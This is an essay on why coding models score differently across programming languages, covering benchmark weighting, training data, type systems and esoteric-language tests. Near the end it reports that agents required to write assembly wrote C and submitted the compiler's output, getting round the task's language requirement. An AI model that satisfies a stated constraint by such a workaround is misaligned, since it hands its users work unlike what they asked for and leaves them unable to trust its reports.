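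The best case for comparing groups is an exam with a question that its makers know should work the same for everyone. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) analyses an exam in which two groups answered questions from the same categories but with different details, a design much like DevBench's. One question was a natural anchor because there was good reason to expect it to work the same way in both groups, and a purely statistical method selected the same question. DevBench has no question that can be justified as an anchor in this way.

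### Averages and the weight of each language

DevBench's overall Pass@1 is 43.5% for GPT-5.5, 43.3% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 40.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. This score is an average that weights the six languages equally. Comparing models on this average requires no anchors, because the weights are the same for every model, but it does require a reason for weighting the languages equally.

Claude Opus 4.7's score of 9.9% in C# may partly reflect a fault in the harness. Without C#, Claude moves from third to first with an average of 46.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 45.4% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 43.3%. Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored zero in C#, rises from sixth to fourth.

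The model with the highest average depends on how much weight C# gets. If the other five languages share the remaining weight equally, Claude Opus 4.7 leads when C# counts for less than about 5%, GPT-5.5 leads between 5% and 18%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro leads above that. DevBench gives C# a weight of 16.7%, just below the point where DeepSeek V4 Pro overtakes GPT-5.5.

Weighting the languages by actual use gives a different result. If Python and JavaScript split their 55% of the telemetry equally and the other four languages split the remaining 45%, the averages are about 46.1% for GPT-5.5, 44.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 43.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. If C++ and C# instead get 9% each, close to their actual share, and Java and TypeScript split the remaining 27%, GPT-5.5 still leads with 46.4%, but Claude (44.8%) moves ahead of DeepSeek (43.8%).

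In each of these calculations, the lead over second place is within its margin of error, roughly 3 to 4 points. The data therefore don't show which of the three models is best on average, and their order depends on the weights used. A company that writes mostly C# and C++ would do better to look at the scores for those two languages than at any average, since DeepSeek V4 Pro leads in both.

The same issue arises with the weight of each problem. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) proposes testing close rankings on problems that show little differential item functioning (DIF) between companies' model families, weighted so that each part of the benchmark keeps its original share of the score. The method selects these problems using only the results of other companies' models, to avoid choosing ones that suit the model under test. Applying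 it to DevBench could show whether the 0.2-point difference between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro depends on a few problems that suit one of them.

### Benchmarks that order the languages differently

Averaged over the nine models in DevBench, scores are highest in Python (40.9%), followed by JavaScript (36.6%), Java (36.4%), C++ (32.1%), TypeScript (30.4%) and C# (24.5%). Without Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Medium 3.5, however, C# averages 30.0%, ahead of both C++ (29.6%) and TypeScript (28.2%).

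On the same benchmark, the LLM judge ranks the languages in almost the opposite order from Pass@1 (Spearman correlation −0.77). Its average scores out of 10 are 7.22 for C#, 7.19 for C++, 7.04 for Java, 6.69 for TypeScript, 6.62 for Python and 6.56 for JavaScript. Most of the spread comes from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the judge rated at least 2.5 points higher in C++ and C# than in Python.

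Ranking the languages by similarity to the reference answer gives yet another order. In DevBench, Java answers are the most similar to the reference on average. *PROBE* (2026), which covers C, C++, Java and Python, also finds the closest resemblance in Java. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in wording on its easiest problems is 0.36 in Java and 0.19 in Python, the lowest of the four.

Even among benchmarks that run tests, the gaps between languages vary widely. This table shows the differences in success rate, in percentage points. A positive number means the language named first scored higher.

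| Benchmark and model | Python − C++ | Python − C# | Rust − C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevBench, average of nine models | +8.8 | +16.4 | – |
| Multi-LCB, GPT-OSS-120B | −1.2 | +13.8 | −1.8 |
| Multi-LCB, Qwen3-235B Thinking | −1.8 | +7.5 | −28.1 |
| AutoCodeBench, Claude Opus 4 | – | −34.6 | – |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (C and C++ combined) | – | – | +29.6 |
| MULTI-SWT-BENCH, Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | +30.0 | – | +22.5 |

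The signs within each column don't agree. Python is 16 points ahead of C# in DevBench and 35 points behind it in AutoCodeBench. If models had a fixed order of strength across languages, and each benchmark's problems were equally hard in every language, the signs would agree apart from chance.

The rows use different models, which can affect the scores considerably. Ivanova and colleagues gave both models in the Multi-LCB rows the same problems, yet the gap between Rust and C++ differs by 26 points from one model to the other. But it's hard to believe that a change of model accounts for a swing of 51 points between Python and C#. Uneven difficulty is a likelier cause, especially in AutoCodeBench, whose filter for easy problems probably worked less well outside its six original languages. A gap of 10 or 15 points in a native benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a difference in ability, because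 the sets of problems could easily differ in difficulty by that much.

Some of the disagreement may also be real. Repairing a large project and writing a short program may draw on different abilities, even in the same language. A model could be better at Rust for one task and at C++ for the other, so each ranking of the languages could be right for its own kind of task.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) requires scores on benchmarks for the same ability to rise and fall together (convergent validity) and the correlations to distinguish one ability from another (discriminant validity). Measurements of how much better models are at Python than at C# currently fail the first requirement.

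However, agreement between benchmarks on the order of languages would be weaker evidence than it seems, because the Python problems could be easier in every benchmark for the same reason. For instance, the researchers may know Python best and write clearer descriptions and tests in it.

A better test is how the gap between two models changes from one language to another, because a difference in difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out. One could run GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the C++ and Python problems of both DevBench and Multi-LCB. If DeepSeek V4 Pro did better relative to GPT-5.5 in C++ than in Python, and by about the same amount in both benchmarks, its relative strength in C++ would probably be real. If it did so only in DevBench, the cause would more likely be DevBench's particular C++ problems or the task of completing code in the middle of a file.

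## Explaining why a model scores higher in one language

Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in C++, relative to GPT-5.5, on both DevBench and Multi-LCB, and nobody could find a fault in either harness. The scores still wouldn't explain why. DeepSeek may have trained its model on more C++ or on more problems like those in the benchmarks. The cause matters to a company thinking of moving a C# service to Go because models write better Go. The gap may come from C#'s design, which will change little, or from the models' training, which may change with the next release.

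People have read causes into this kind of data before. In 2014, Baishakhi Ray and colleagues counted bug fixes in 729 GitHub projects and reported that 11 of 17 languages had more or fewer bugs than average, after allowing for each project's age, size and number of developers. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*. Ray's team had identified bug fixes by searching change descriptions for words such as "error" and "fix". Berger and colleagues estimated that 36% of the changes labelled this way weren't bug fixes. After they corrected the labels and the statistics, only four languages still differed from the average, and by very little. In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) reply that they had reported only a weak association and had warned that it might have other causes,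 such as the kind of programmer who chooses a language. Yet 26 of the 30 citations that discussed the results described the languages as affecting quality.

### How much code the model has seen

The most common explanation for a gap between languages is the amount of training data. AI companies rarely publish theirs, so researchers look at public collections. The largest, The Stack v2, covers 619 languages, and ten of them make up over 90% of it. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report shares of 17.04% for JavaScript, 8.38% for Java, 5.41% for C++ and 3.56% for Python, but only 0.53% for Lua, 0.35% for R, 0.10% for Julia and 0.07% for Fortran.

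In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2023) plotted the MultiPL-E scores of StarCoderBase, an open model with public training data, against each language's share of that data. The scores generally rise with the share.

The pattern is much weaker among the big languages. Java has more than twice Python's share of The Stack v2 and JavaScript has almost five times as much, but the models tested on DevBench score highest in Python. On MultiPL-E, Codex did about as well in Scala as in Python, although far fewer people publish Scala code. The shares also depend on whether duplicate files are counted. Without them, Java and Python are about the same size, around 200 GB each.

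A language with a lot of public code also has more users and better documentation, and AI companies have more reason to improve their models in it. Much of that improvement happens in post-training, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets graded. A correlation between scores and the amount of public code can't show which of these factors raises the scores. Experiments that change a model's training and then retest it provide much better evidence.

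### Changing the training

Cassano and colleagues produced more training data for Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket with a method called MultiPL-T. They started with well-documented Python functions, had a model write tests for them, and kept the 133,168 functions whose tests ran correctly and covered most of the code. StarCoderBase then translated these functions into the five languages. Its translations were often wrong, so the researchers had it try each function many times, converted the tests to each language mechanically, and kept only the translations that passed. According to Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, 50 to 100 attempts yielded a working translation for about 30% of the functions.

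The result was tens of thousands of new examples. Models trained further on these examples did better in all five languages than models given other kinds of further training. Training for longer on the existing code in a rare language was inefficient and sometimes lowered the scores. StarCoderBase's examples also improved Code Llama models that were larger and more capable than StarCoderBase.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues went further with Agnostics, which needs no example solutions. They had small open models practise 5,369 programming contest problems in one of five low-resource languages: Lua, Julia, R, OCaml or Fortran. For each problem, the model writes 32 programs. A program earns a reward R of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training method then calculates how much better or worse each program did than the group:

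advantage = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of the 32 programs pass, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failing one about −0.26. Training then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 32 fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that problem. This was the usual outcome at first in Fortran, where Qwen 3 4B solved a problem in only 0.09% of attempts before this training. If attempts were independent, about one group of 32 in every 35 groups would contain a success. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues therefore added advice on common Fortran mistakes to the training prompt, and left it out when they tested the model.

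These are the Pass@1 scores on a separate set of contest problems. Each trained score belongs to a model that practised only that language.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Fortran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 4B after Agnostics | 23% | 22% | 15% | 7% | 15% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B after Agnostics | 25% | 25% | 19% | 7% | 17% |
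| Qwen 3 32B, without Agnostics | 22% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 1% |

The models could have become better at contest problems in general, which would raise their scores in any language. But Qwen 3 32B is eight times the size of the 4B model and still solves only 1% of the problems in Fortran, so general problem-solving skill doesn't help much without knowledge of Fortran. The 4B model's mistakes also changed. In a sample of its OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35% and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, while the share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues suggest that the simpler mistakes had been hiding the logic errors. A language model labelled the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

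Some of the gain may come from learning to read input and print answers. On MultiPL-E, where the model writes a function and does neither, the 4B model gained only 3 points each in Lua and Julia and 7 in R. A useful control would be to train the same model on the same problems in Python and test it in Fortran.

Even so, this is strong evidence that a small model's score in a rare language can reflect a lack of practice more than a lack of ability. The models gained 15 points from their own attempts and a set of tests, without any new Fortran code written by people. We can infer less from it about a gap between C# and Python in the best current models, which have seen plenty of both. For those models, the companies' post-training choices could matter more than the amount of public code, but nobody outside the companies can check.

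### Types and language design

Many programmers believe that static types, which a compiler checks before the program runs, help coding agents. If an agent writes `customer.adress` in TypeScript, the compiler reports the misspelling within seconds. In JavaScript, the expression produces an empty value, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a test uses the address.

People often argue that static types help coding agents by citing a 2025 finding that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors. Nazarova (2026), in *Type errors cost our coding agents under 1% of their time*, points out that this figure shows which errors stop typed code from compiling, not whether agents finish more tasks. Nazarova runs Evil Martians, a Ruby consultancy that built the official coding-agent benchmark for the web framework Ruby on Rails. The company has an interest in the answer because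 Ruby has no static types by default, but it has published its runs and scripts.

Evil Martians compared results on repairs to real projects in ten languages. On tasks of the same difficulty, agents solved about 65% in both typed and dynamic languages. TypeScript did no better than JavaScript in any of three public benchmarks after Evil Martians corrected how the benchmarks labelled the two languages. Agents ran TypeScript's type checker, which is supposed to help them, in only about one run in ten.

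A comparison of ten languages depends on how well one can measure the difficulty of their tasks, and scores alone can't measure it. Evil Martians' other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the language, libraries and application the same and changing only the types. It used a Rails application in plain Ruby and in versions with Sorbet or RBS, two systems that add types to Ruby. The agents, which were told to check types, solved 57% to 61% of the tasks with types and 58% without, and the type tools took up 20% to 28% of their time. But there were only 104 runs. If they were divided evenly, each version had about 35, and each solve rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 10 points.

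Other evidence mildly favours types. *Type checking agentic workflows*, from the makers of the Python type checker Pyrefly, reports an improvement of about 4.5 percentage points in an internal experiment that gave models a type checker. Pyrefly's developers have an interest in the opposite answer to Evil Martians'. They are unsure whether the gain came from that particular type checker or from how they selected and filtered the errors they passed to the model.

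#### Luu's experiments

In August 2026, Dan Luu tested the claim that dynamic languages are better for agents because their programs are shorter. Before testing, Luu wrote down a guess, with 95% confidence, that a general advantage for dynamic languages would not hold up. Luu was 98% confident that very compact languages such as J would lose the lead they had on tiny problems, but only 60% confident that static languages would do somewhat better at the model's highest effort level.

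In the first experiment, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol received the specification of Zstandard, a compression format, and had to write a complete decompressor without access to the internet or the tests. At medium effort, the popular dynamic languages gave cheaper and more correct programs than the static ones. At the highest effort, results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. In the second experiment, agents rebuilt Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, and Luu scored them on tests they hadn't seen. Whether a language was static or dynamic again made little difference. Luu judged the two confident guesses right and the third probably wrong.

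More popular languages tended to do better in both experiments, which fits the training-data explanation. But a single habit of the model can decide a language's score. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 Clojure programs for Zstandard failed tests because they converted numbers to bytes with the wrong function:

```clojure
(byte 200)            ; error: out of range
(unchecked-byte 200)  ; works, and stores the same eight bits
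```

One can reasonably blame either Clojure, for having a function that rejects half of the possible byte values, or the model's training, for not teaching it to avoid that function. The language makes the mistake possible, and training determines how often the model makes it. Clojure scores were much higher on Pandoc, where programs seldom handle raw bytes.

These experiments are good evidence against a large, general advantage for either kind of language, because such an advantage should appear at both effort levels and for both programs. They are weak evidence about any particular language, because they cover only two tasks and the set-up may still have faults. Luu fixed more than 100, counting each language separately, and expects that others remain. For example, Zig had an old compiler, and the Haskell instructions prohibited a standard library for handling bytes.

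Scores based only on hidden tests also leave out some of the benefit of types and related checks. A quick search for memory errors found them in every C version of Pandoc and in all but one of the C++ versions. One C program read memory outside its own data when it received an incomplete table. Rust's compiler prevents most of these errors. Fixing them in the C and C++ programs would take more tokens, and Luu estimates that those programs would then cost well over what the Rust ones did.

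#### Equal scores at unequal cost

A language can also make work harder without lowering the score. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models the same 100 contest problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and let them run the tests freely within a 40-turn limit. Accuracy hardly differed between languages, except that Gemma, one of the smaller models, did much worse in OCaml. But the models wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens in OCaml as in Python.

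Familiarity with the language fits this better than static types do, since Java has static types too and Gemma wrote no more in Java than in Python. Qwen3.6, another of the smaller models, typically needed six turns to write its first correct program in OCaml and one in Python. Wu and colleagues found that agents kept producing programs that didn't compile in less familiar languages, and that they sometimes wrote a Python version first. As with the chess engines, the extra work would probably have lowered the score under a tighter budget.

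Luu objects that these problems are small and that agents that can see all the tests tend to write brittle code, so the cost ratios may not hold for larger programs.

### Languages that almost nobody uses

If general programming skill were enough, a strong model should manage in a language it has hardly seen, given a description of its rules. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested this with five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck's commands are single characters that move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. This program reads two digits and prints their sum, if the sum is below ten:

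```
,>,<[->+<]>
------------------------------------------------.
```

The first line reads both digits and adds one cell to the other. Computers store the character "2" as the number 50 and "3" as 51, so the sum is 101. The 48 minus signs reduce it to 53, the number for "5".

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and gave the models each language's documentation. The best models solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. The highest score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, where a program is a two-dimensional grid of characters. In these languages, no model solved a problem above the easiest of the four difficulty levels, and adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

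The problems were the same in every language, so they can't have been too hard in themselves. Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse in scores mainly to scarce training data. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. Sharma and Chopra also argue that difficulty alone can't be the cause, because AI systems have won medals at mathematical olympiads and solved open research problems.

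That argument confuses the difficulty of finding a solution, as in an olympiad problem, with the difficulty of writing it down, as when adding two digits in Brainfuck. An experienced programmer with the manual would also make many mistakes in Brainfuck. The scores don't closely follow the number of projects in each language either. Whitespace, which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, has more projects than Befunge-98 (125 against 86), yet the models failed every Whitespace problem. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause, and suggest inventing small languages with equally complicated rules and varying how much of each a model sees in training.

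In a follow-up three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same 80 problems to agents that could save files, run programs as many times as needed, and submit three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 had scored 2.5% in Brainfuck and 0% in Whitespace when it answered once, but scored 98.8% and 100% as an agent. The low scores in the first study therefore depended heavily on the format and are weak evidence of what the model could achieve with ordinary tools.

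### When the agent writes a program that writes the program

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck, a technique called metaprogramming, instead of writing Brainfuck directly. In one problem, Opus first submitted 1,884 characters of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. In the generator, a memory cell can have a name such as `total`, and a function for printing a number can be reused in every later problem.

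Sharma and colleagues then forbade generators, and also tried other languages for writing them. The table gives the number of Brainfuck problems solved, out of 80:

| How the agent produced the Brainfuck | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |
| Written directly | 27 | 29 |

The agents' skill in a familiar language accounts for more than half of their Brainfuck scores. That language doesn't have to be Python. Opus scored lower with Rust, but the difference could be chance.

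Weaker models lacked the ability to build the generator more than they lacked the idea of using one. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received written advice to use one, it still solved 12 problems. When it received a library of working Python helper functions, without solutions to any of the problems, it solved 64. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the Claude models, improved only from 4 to 7 with the same library. A model with enough general skill can therefore make up for unfamiliarity with a language by building tools, so general skill and familiarity aren't competing explanations here.

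This makes the score ambiguous. GPT-5.4's 79 out of 80 is excellent evidence that it can deliver working Brainfuck programs, but 29 out of 80 is a fairer measure of how well it writes Brainfuck. The difference would matter little to somebody who only wants to run the program, but a great deal to a bank that asks an agent for COBOL and has to maintain the result. If the agent generated the COBOL with a Python script, the bank's programmers would need to keep the script and edit that, or work on code that no person or model wrote directly.

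Agents also do this with less exotic languages. In Luu's first attempt at the Zstandard experiment, agents that had to work in assembly language, which is close to machine code, wrote the decompressor in C and submitted the compiler's output. Assembly scored about as well as other languages in that attempt, but under the corrected rules it was far more expensive, and on Pandoc it also did much worse.

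Banning generators would make a score easier to interpret as knowledge of the language, but it would also forbid something that good programmers do. Running both versions, as Sharma and colleagues did for Brainfuck, doubles the number of runs but measures knowledge of the language separately from the ability to write a generator. A Python prototype is harder to ban or detect, because an agent can plan in Python and then write every line of the OCaml by hand. Testing the finished OCaml can't show whether its structure came from a Python draft.
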